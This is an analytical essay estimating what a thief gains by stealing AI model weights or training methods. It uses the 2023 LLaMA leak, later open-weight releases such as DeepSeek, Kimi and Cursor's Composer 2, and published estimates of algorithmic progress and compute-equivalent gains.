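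That seems right about the frontier, but open models do change what the thief gains. Suppose an attack requires a model that scores 155 on Epoch's index, and the thief has stolen one that scores 160. If open models also gain 14 points a year, they will pass 155 about four months before they reach 160. From then on, anyone can attempt the attack without stealing anything. A stolen model can therefore lose its advantage for misuse sooner than its advantage for competition. The world is no safer then, since more people can do the harm, but the theft no longer adds much to the danger.

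In hacking, models that anyone can download for free may already have passed some of these thresholds, so attackers may not need to steal one. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has since published, completed a network-attack test called "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and the evaluators gave the model its initial access. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

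Defenders can also make an old model less useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. A theft shortens that time, but as defenders fix security flaws, a model from the previous year will find fewer left to exploit. There is no equally quick way to protect people against a new pathogen, so Nevo's argument is stronger for biological weapons, which he named as a particular concern.

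In August 2024 he also made a bolder claim about competition, that theft might give an attacker "years of advantage" over where it would otherwise have been. The history of GPT-4 gave this claim some support. On Epoch AI's scores, no open-weight model passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023 until Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, 16 months later. But GPT-4 was unusually far ahead. It scored about 3 points above the trend line when the frontier was gaining only 6 points a year, so it was roughly half a year early. None of the ten later models in the table above kept its advantage for more than about nine months.

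Stolen weights give an attacker an advantage only until a free model catches up, because the attacker could have used that model without the theft. This counts against Nevo's claim even when the attacker couldn't have trained a comparable model itself for years. A single theft would gain it years only if the stolen model were much further ahead of the free models than GPT-4 was, or if open-weight developers stopped publishing.

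Repeated theft is a more plausible way to gain years of advantage. In the same interview, Nevo describes the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access to the organisations they broke into. With similar access to a leading AI developer, a thief could steal each better model the developer trained, and the older weights' loss of value would hardly matter until someone discovered the break-in.

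## What do the 2023 LLaMA leak and later open-weight releases show?

The closest thing to a public test of weight theft was the March 2023 leak of the weights of LLaMA, Meta's language model. Meta had already published a paper on how it trained the model, so outsiders could either use the leaked weights or follow the paper to train their own model. Different groups took each approach, and several published their costs.

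### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks and that LLaMA became the most powerful language model available to the public. Fortune (2023), citing Vice, reports that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

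*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper accompanying the models, had already disclosed the proportions of each data source, the number and width of the layers, the learning rates and the optimisation method. The architecture combined three refinements of the transformer that other developers had published. The main departure was to train small models for much longer than the Chinchilla paper recommended. That paper recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights, but LLaMA's 7-billion model was still improving after a trillion. Training this way uses more compute than necessary to reach a given performance, but the finished model needs less compute to run. The 13-billion version beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks.

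The leak therefore added only the weights to what was already public. The final training runs for the four models took about 1.8 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and some 780 megawatt-hours of electricity. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 2,638 megawatt-hours, so the final runs used less than a third. Much of the rest presumably went on experiments and abandoned runs. A group that followed the published recipe could skip most of those but still had to pay for a final run, which a group with the weights could also skip.

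### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was a base model, which continued a text rather than answering a question. Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, considered this its biggest weakness. A Stanford team fixed it within 17 days of Meta's announcement. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same style for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison judged by the five student authors, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89. The team acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

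A second team, led from Berkeley, released Vicuna on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. The developers called this evaluation "non-scientific" and said Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

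Such scores probably overstated how good these models were. Later in 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, tested several models of this kind. Human raters liked the answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, and they hardly improved on the base model at tasks that the copied conversations did not cover. The paper concluded that the better way to improve open models was to build better base models, which is the expensive part of developing them.

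Even so, building on Meta's model saved a great deal of computing. Training Alpaca took 24 chip-hours, while Meta had used 82,432 to train the underlying model. At the Stanford team's price of at most about $4 per chip-hour, Meta's run would have cost up to $340,000.

Some of this work did not require the leak. As academics, the Stanford researchers were eligible for access under Meta's terms, and they asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights of their own. Alpaca is evidence of the value of having weights, however they were obtained. Both teams also depended on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so their results came from both weights and distillation.

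### RedPajama and OpenLLaMA

Other groups wanted a model they could use commercially, which LLaMA's licence did not allow. Together AI, an American company, and several university groups launched RedPajama on 17 April to reproduce LLaMA from the published description. They first rebuilt the training data, which came to 1.2 trillion tokens.

Reproducing LLaMA's training data was harder than Meta's paper made it look. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, list the gaps they had to fill. LLaMA's largest data source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but Meta did not specify which snapshots of the archive it had used. Meta also gave few details of how it had trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled those cited as references on Wikipedia. The RedPajama team had to guess, then adjust its filters until the amount of text roughly matched Meta's figures.

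The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 3,072 older V100 chips in Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They had to rebuild standard software to run on Summit's unusual processors. The V100 also lacks a number format that keeps modern training runs stable, so they used a learning rate less than half of Meta's. The finished base model, released on 6 June, scored 4.1 points below LLaMA-7B on HELM, a broad set of benchmarks. Weber and colleagues suspect that both the number format and the guesses about LLaMA's training data lowered the score, but they couldn't separate the two effects.

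OpenLM Research trained OpenLLaMA on the RedPajama data, and Willison (2023) noted its first preview on 3 May, after 200 billion tokens of training. *OpenLLaMA* lists finished models with 3 and 7 billion weights, each trained on a trillion tokens and licensed for commercial use. The developers claim performance comparable to the original LLaMA, in a description reproduced by the software directory Ecosyste.ms. At about 1,900 tokens per second on each of Google's TPU v4 chips, training on a trillion tokens takes roughly 150,000 chip-hours, which costs about $500,000 at list price.

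| Model | Started from | Compute | Cost | Days after Meta's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Weights | 24 A100-hours | under $600 with data | 17 |
| Vicuna 13B | Weights | about 192 A100-hours | about $300 | 34 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Recipe | about 150,000 TPU-hours | about $500,000 | 68 (early preview) |
| RedPajama 7B | Recipe | 3,072 V100 chips | donated computer time | 102 |

The leaked LLaMA weights saved far more time and money than the recipe did. Groups that used the recipe to train their own base model spent hundreds of times as much as groups that started from the leaked weights. They finished months later, with a model that was at best about as good as the leaked one.

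The money bought them independence from Meta's licence. Alpaca and Vicuna remained bound by it, while anyone could build a business on RedPajama or change its data and train again. By June 2023, according to Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023), others had used the dataset to train more than 100 models. The RedPajama model was soon out of date, but the data remained useful, and Weber and colleagues name Snowflake, Salesforce and the Allen Institute for AI among its later users.

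A thief has already broken the law, so it has little reason to spend $500,000 to escape a licence. It might still want to train its own model, either to avoid revealing the theft or to gain practice in training.

### Who went on to compete?

On 4 May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". The memo argued that volunteers working on LLaMA were solving problems within weeks that the large companies still struggled with, and at a tiny fraction of the cost. It called Meta the clear winner because outsiders were improving Meta's design for free. Fortune (2024) reports that after the leaked model caught on with developers, two of Meta's research leaders pressed for a wide release of its successor, Llama 2, because they expected it to improve faster and at lower cost.

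The memo was right about how quickly people would adapt the model, but too pessimistic about Google's position. GPT-4 came out eleven days after the leak. Thousands of people had LLaMA's weights, but fine-tuning them did not produce a model as capable as GPT-4. The first open-weight model to surpass GPT-4 was Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained from scratch and released 16 months later.

Nobody has counted how many users of the weights later trained a competitive model of their own. The Stanford and Berkeley teams did not train one, although neither was trying to. The best-known developers who learned from LLaMA and went on to compete used its design or the know-how behind it. DeepSeek trained its first general language model, described in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), from scratch on two trillion tokens, largely following LLaMA's architecture. Two of the LLaMA paper's authors helped found Mistral,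 a French company, in April 2023. Its first model, released that September, outperformed the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral reported, with little more than half as many weights. These developers chose to train their own models even though they had free access to Meta's weights, but they also had chips, money and experienced staff, so their success doesn't show that the design alone would have been enough.

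For users with narrower aims, the weights were enough. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them once the weights were public. Meta dismissed the Llama model as outdated, and the researchers' claims about ChatBIT's performance are hard to check. Still, the case shows a state-linked group using weights much as a thief would, by adding a modest amount of specialist data and ignoring the owner's conditions.

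### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Cursor

By 2025 open-weight models were much closer to the frontier, and some developers published detailed reports with them. DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the reinforcement learning used to train it. For each problem, the model generates several answers, and training favours those that score above their average.

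The R1 report contains an unusually direct comparison of the two assets. DeepSeek improved one open model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition after DeepSeek applied its reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on answers written by the full R1. Someone with a small model would thus have gained more from access to R1 than from R1's training method. DeepSeek added that going beyond the present limits of such models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

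Even a detailed report can leave out what makes a method work. Within two months, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning result on the same Qwen model. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that a straightforward version of the published method scored only 30 points on the competition problems, compared with DeepSeek's 47. The team reached 50 after working out several changes, such as skipping problems that the model always solved or always failed, since these teach it nothing. They then published their own code and data. The published method helped a strong team, which quickly worked out the missing parts, but a weaker team might have been stuck at 30.

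OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, describing their architecture but giving few details of their data or training. Anyone can run or fine-tune the models, but a rival developer learns little from them about how to train the next OpenAI model.

Companies have borrowed both published architectures and open weights. Moonshot's Kimi is now among the strongest open-weight model families, along with Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's own models. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot adopted an architecture similar to the one DeepSeek had published for V3, changed some of its proportions and trained new weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built on existing weights instead. It released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 after a user spotted signs of Kimi in the model. Cursor said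 that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model, and its own training for the rest.

If that figure is right, the weights saved Cursor a much smaller share of the total compute than LLaMA's weights saved the Alpaca team. But Cursor also didn't have to learn pre-training, so it could concentrate on the programming tasks it knew best. Moonshot has since built successors to its own base model, while Cursor would need another open release or its own pre-training effort to get a better one.

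### How far the comparison carries over to theft

LLaMA trailed the best models of its day. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Touvron and colleagues measured 63.4% for its largest version, compared with 69.3% for Google's PaLM, and their instruction-tuned version was well behind OpenAI's best model. People who downloaded LLaMA got a cheap, adaptable model, but it would not have put a leading developer ahead, as a stolen frontier model might.

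A model stolen today would also be more finished than LLaMA, which had only been pre-trained, leaving its users to do the post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says that improvements increasingly come from post-training. A thief who copies a finished model gets the results of that work too. In this respect the LLaMA leak understates what stolen weights are worth today, but it also overstates how easily people could use them, because the smaller LLaMA models ran on a single chip.

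Another difference is that RedPajama and OpenLLaMA followed a recipe Meta had published. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, observe that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and methods in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4. As leading developers publish less, they argue, their methods spread only through leaks, departing employees or independent discovery. RedPajama and OpenLLaMA are therefore better evidence of the cost of carrying out a known recipe than of the value of stealing an unknown one, which depends on how far it is ahead of what the rival already knows.

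Finally, the people who improved LLaMA worked in the open, so they could build on each other's work. Vicuna's developers built on Alpaca's training code, and OpenLLaMA used RedPajama's data. A thief that wants to keep its theft secret has to do without that help. A state could make up for some of it because it would have far more money and staff than a few students with eight rented chips.

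## How much computing power are algorithmic secrets worth?

How much computing power stolen methods are worth depends on how quickly AI methods improve and how far the developer's methods are ahead of the rival's. Researchers have often estimated the speed of improvement, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the range of their results at 3x to 60x a year. At 3x a year, the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. The developer's lead matters at least as much, but hardly anyone has measured it.

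### Estimating the yearly gain

Most researchers estimate how much compute better algorithms save by comparing existing models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability. The usual baseline comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better pre-training methods halved the compute needed for the same performance every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 2x to 6x a year, which is the range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives.

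Better methods are hard to separate from bigger budgets because developers' methods improved as their budgets grew. The estimate also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time, as Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If that were true, no developer would have secrets worth stealing. Ho also cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that progress could turn out to be as much as nine times slower once this assumption is corrected.

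Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled a different problem, which is that models outgrow most benchmarks within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the model's methods. To estimate k, they compared Llama models of different sizes within each generation, because Meta had trained these with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of

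exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result is very sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The estimate is 5x a year using the original LLaMA models, 4x using Llama 2 and 20x using Llama 3.1. Including the statistical error in each, the range is 1x to 50x. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. The estimate of 6x depends on a slope fitted to only twelve models, four from each generation, all from one company.

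### Matching an old model or building a better one

The estimate of 60x comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. This minimum fell by between 2x and 30,000x a year, depending on the level, with a weighted average of almost 60x and a median of 16x. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth of the training compute, which is a reduction of roughly 40x a year.

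A critic in the comments suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had inflated the result. Without them, Scher got an average of 44x and the same median. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method was unreliable, because its results varied widely and seemed to depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. The critic also thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. After weighing other work, Scher settled on 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

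Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A developer doing this knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the older model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model distilled from Google's BERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. That cut compute more than thirtyfold, but it didn't help anyone build a model better than BERT. A developer trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to copy from, so its methods probably improve more slowly than catch-up figures suggest. Nobody can measure the rate of improvement at the frontier directly, because that would require someone to have trained an enormous model with outdated methods.

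The rate at the frontier is the better guide to what algorithmic secrets are worth. A rival can already distil released models without stealing any methods, so the savings from distillation shouldn't count towards the secrets' value. It would steal methods to match or beat a model whose outputs it can't yet collect.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer work has not settled the matter. In the 2026 article, Ho's best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. This includes post-training, which earlier estimates mostly missed because developers publish little about the compute they spend on it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) and found that methods shared across the industry became 7.5x more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3x to 4x a year.

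*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent figure, about 2.5x a year. That figure pools four earlier estimates and gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and presumably knows its unpublished methods, guessed about 4x a year in 2025.

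| Source | What it estimates | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 2x to 6x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models, mostly pre-training | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers | 3x to 4x | – |
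| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running a model | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

Apart from catch-up, the central estimates lie between about 2.5x and 10x a year.

### From a lead in methods to a multiple of compute

If methods improve by a factor of g each year and the developer's methods are L years ahead of the rival's, then stealing them is worth

g^L

times the rival's training compute. This is the compute-equivalent gain of the developer's methods over the rival's.

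| Lead | 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 100 | 3,600 |

The disagreement over the yearly gain matters little for a lead of four months, because even the difference between 3x and 60x changes the computing power the secrets are worth by less than threefold. For a lead of two years, the same difference changes it 400-fold.

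Even a small gain in training efficiency is worth a lot of money to a large developer. For a rival that trains on 100,000 chips, a 1.8x gain is equivalent to another 80,000 chips, which would cost $2.4 billion at $30,000 each. The training compute of the largest models has grown about 5x a year, so the theft would save such a rival four or five months of expansion.

The formula assumes that progress is smooth and that the thief gets all of the developer's methods and can make them work. A real thief may get only a few methods, and their value varies widely. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a gain of 10x to 50x in large training runs. Multi-query attention, which makes models cheaper to run, saves no training compute.

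A thief also can't expect the gains from several methods to multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured common improvements one at a time on small models, and most saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the individual gains came to 21.7x over an older design called the LSTM, but combining the same improvements in one model gave only 7.9x, presumably because some of them solve the same problem.

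### How far ahead are the developer's methods?

Free models have taken about four to nine months to match the record-setting closed ones. That lag reflects compute as well as methods, so it is not a suitable value for L. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from better hardware, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better methods to get growth in effective compute of about 11x a year. At that rate, a lag of seven months corresponds to a factor of 4 in effective compute.

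The more compute the rival has, the more of this factor comes from the leader's methods. If an open-weight developer trains with as much compute as the leader and is still seven months behind, the leader's methods must account for the whole factor of 4, which is twice what the table above gives for a seven-month lead at 3x a year. If it has half as much compute, methods account for a factor of 2. If it has only a quarter as much, its methods are already as good as the leader's, and it has little to gain by stealing the leader's. Distillation complicates this estimate, because a developer that trains on the leader's outputs can keep up with worse methods.

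The lag also compares only released models. Researchers at a leading company are already working on methods for later models, and a thief who copies their notes gets those too. If these unreleased methods extend a four-month lead to ten months, and algorithms improve 3x a year, the theft is worth a 2.5x increase in computing power instead of 1.4x.

Mertens and colleagues come closer to measuring the gap in methods. They estimated how much performance each developer gets from a given amount of training compute, after allowing for the release dates of its models. Their coefficients imply that OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek and 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba's Qwen team. These ratios are very rough because OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so the paper relies on outside guesses, and the standard error on OpenAI's efficiency is a factor of about 7 in either direction.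 The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. The measured differences also reflect better data and better teacher models, which a rival who stole only methods would not get.

The same paper reports that some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, but this applies to small models. It attributes 80 to 90% of performance among the best models to training compute. Efficiency also varies within a single company, with a 41-fold difference between models near the top and bottom of the range. The efficiency a thief could copy would therefore depend largely on which model's recipe they took.

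Rivals at the frontier have even less to gain from one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's scale. Their estimate of k converts that gap to a factor of about 3 in effective compute, which includes any differences in hardware budgets.

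### Deducting what is already public

Only unpublished methods are worth stealing, but the yearly estimates also count published ones, which have historically made up most of the total. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the cumulative gain of 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They could reconstruct 3,360x, and 88% of that (on a logarithmic scale) came from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Google and DeepMind published both, so a rival in 2023 did not need to steal them. The 88% figure is uncertain because the reconstruction extrapolates from very small experiments.

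If only a share u of the developer's lead is unpublished, again on a logarithmic scale, the theft is worth

g^(u × L)

If the lead is one year at 6x and half of it is published, the value falls from 6 to about 2.4. This deduction applies when the rival has not caught up with the literature. If the rival already uses every published method, it lacks only the unpublished ones, so u is 1.

The cost of data also reduces what algorithmic secrets are worth. In the 2026 article, Ho argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, especially data that other models have generated or filtered. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A rival that steals only the method for producing good data must still pay to produce the data, so it gains less from the method than its savings in training compute suggest.

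### Ten to a hundred times the compute?

The best-known estimate of what algorithmic secrets are worth is much higher than most of the figures so far. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American secrets, if kept, could easily be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He assumed that methods improve about 3x a year and that American developers would by default be years ahead. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers.

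At 3x a year, a factor of 10 requires a lead of about two years and a factor of 100 a lead of about four. The record-setting models in the earlier comparison were at most nine months ahead of free ones. If unreleased methods add another six months, the lead would be 10 to 15 months, which is worth only 2.5x to 4x. At Ho's faster rate of 10x a year, the same lead is worth 7x to 18x, so the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range is possible, but a factor of 100 would still require a lead of two years.

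Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that open models were good in 2024 because developers had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. The leading developers had since stopped doing so, and he expected the gap between their models and open ones to widen dramatically over the next couple of years. More than two years later, open models still catch up within months.

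He could reply that the secrets have leaked. *Situational Awareness* describes researchers talking freely at parties in San Francisco, and repeats a rumour that ByteDance tried to recruit almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. If leaks keep the gap small, stopping all of them might be worth 10x or more to the United States, even though one more theft would bring China very little. But distillation and independent discovery would also keep the gap small, and no public evidence shows how much each contributes.

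Aschenbrenner also argues that a new paradigm may have no equivalent in compute. He expected developers to run out of training data, after which larger clusters would no longer produce better models. The scaling law behind the Chinchilla result supports this reasoning. If the amount of data D can't grow, the loss can't fall below E + B/D^β, however large the model becomes. No amount of extra compute could get the old methods below this floor, so a method that does get below it would give a rival who lacked it an infinite compute-equivalent gain.

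Reasoning models are the closest thing to a test of this argument. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next paradigm, and OpenAI used it to build o1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to roughly 10x more compute, although these models also use more compute whenever they run. At 3x a year, ordinary progress would take about two years to produce the same gain, so a single breakthrough can be worth far more than the formula suggests for a short lead. But OpenAI released the first o1 models in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own version of the method in January 2025, so a thief who stole OpenAI's method on the day of release would have had it only about four months before it was public.

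## How much does a stolen recipe's value depend on the thief's own computing power?

A stolen recipe multiplies the effect of the thief's own training compute, so it is worth most to a thief with a lot of compute. Stolen weights, by contrast, are the product of compute the developer has already used. Economists would call a recipe and a training cluster complements, because each is worth more to someone who has the other.

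### A large thief and a small one

Suppose the leading developer trains its model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and has a secret with a compute-equivalent gain of 3, so a developer without the secret would need 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations to match it. Two rivals steal the secret. One can use 10²⁶ operations for a training run, the other only 10²³. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a three-month run would take 32,000 chips for the larger rival and 32 for the smaller one. Those 32 chips would also be enough to run a stolen trillion-weight model for a team of 200.

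| | Larger thief | Smaller thief |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | 10²³ operations |
| Chips, for a three-month run | 32,000 | 32 |
| Share of the leader's effective compute before the theft | 1/15 | 1/15,000 |
| Share with the stolen recipe | 1/5 | 1/5,000 |
| Share embodied in the stolen weights | all of it | all of it |

The recipe triples both thieves' effective compute, but the larger thief gains a thousand times more from it. For the larger thief, the recipe is equivalent to 64,000 extra chips, which would cost $1.9 billion at $30,000 each. For the smaller thief, it is equivalent to 64 extra chips, or $1.9 million. Either thief would need about 480,000 chips, at a cost of some $14 billion, to match the leader's model using its own old methods. The smaller thief, with 32 chips, would never consider spending that, so the weights are not worth $14 billion to it. But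 the weights save both thieves about the same amount of training, while the savings from the recipe depend on how many chips the thief has.

On these assumptions, the thief gets a better model from the recipe than from the weights only if it has more training compute than the leader. With equal compute, it could use the recipe to train a model equivalent to the leader's. With less, the weights give it a better model, at least until it trains its next generation.

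The smaller thief also has to compete with free models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, one such model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. In three months, 32 chips provide about 69,000. Even if the stolen recipe made training three times as efficient, the thief would probably train a worse model than it could have downloaded.

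### Gains that grow with scale

So far the secret has been worth 3x to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important improvements don't work that way. They define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C). If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance, the new method needs

C / f(C)

For a scale-dependent improvement, f rises with C, so large developers save a bigger fraction of their compute than small ones.

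In their tests of single components, on a transformer with 3.6 million weights, most gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44x gain over the original, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input) gave 1.17x. The learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. The combined gain was only 7.9x, even including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer.

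Gundlach and colleagues suggest why the separate gains don't multiply. An old component put back into a modern model might work poorly because the parts around it don't fit it, just as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A thief who adds one stolen component to a system of a different design could have the same trouble.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, all with fewer than 30 million weights, to see how quickly each improved with compute. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder fell in proportion to

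- C^(−0.093) for the transformer
- C^(−0.067) for the LSTM

The transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the two loss curves to the scale of notable models in 2017 gives a gain of about 77x. But the 2017-style transformer improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one, with an exponent of −0.089, so the later refinements save roughly the same fraction of compute at any scale.

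Gundlach and colleagues calculated the second scale-dependent gain instead of measuring it. Their formula for the benefit of switching from a 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule gives about 1.2x at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and 7x at 10²³. These estimates assume developers followed the 2020 rule, which is unclear for many models.

At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale used for 2023, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer improves efficiency by 352x, and the Chinchilla rule improves it by 3.7x. The benefit of both changes depends on scale, and together they account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured logarithmically. The other improvements, which help equally at any scale, account for only 2.6x. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from scaling up a handful of scale-dependent changes.

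Scale dependence could make a stolen recipe useless to a small thief. Suppose the leader's secret is worth 3x at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and steepens the curve as much as the transformer did. For a thief with C operations, the gain would then be

3 × (C / (5 × 10²⁶))^0.39

where 0.39 is the ratio of the two exponents minus one. The larger thief's gain falls from 3x to 1.6x, which takes it to about a ninth of the leader's effective compute instead of a fifth. For the smaller thief the formula gives 0.11x, so the stolen method would be much worse than the one it already uses. The transformer was an exceptionally large step, and most secrets probably fall somewhere between this case and a constant 3x.

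The evidence for curves this steep is thin. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates them to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest experiment. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total for all improvements depends on the gap between the two exponents. Widening or narrowing the gap by 25% moved the total from 3,360x to as much as 35,860x or as little as 485x. They also note that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

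Their estimate for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations has little bearing on theft, because one H100 performs that many in under a minute and nobody training at that scale would steal a frontier recipe. At that scale, they estimate, algorithms may have improved only about 20x over the period, less than the 32x that ten years of Moore's law would give for hardware. Even the smaller thief trains with nearly eight times the compute of their 2023 reference point, and it already uses transformers. The recipe's value to that thief depends on whether the leader's current secrets lose their value when compute falls from 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²³ operations, and no published experiment covers that range.

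### What works on small models

Sanderson and colleagues tested similar methods on somewhat larger models, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each took to match the final loss of an unimproved model. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
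| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.5x | 1.8x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

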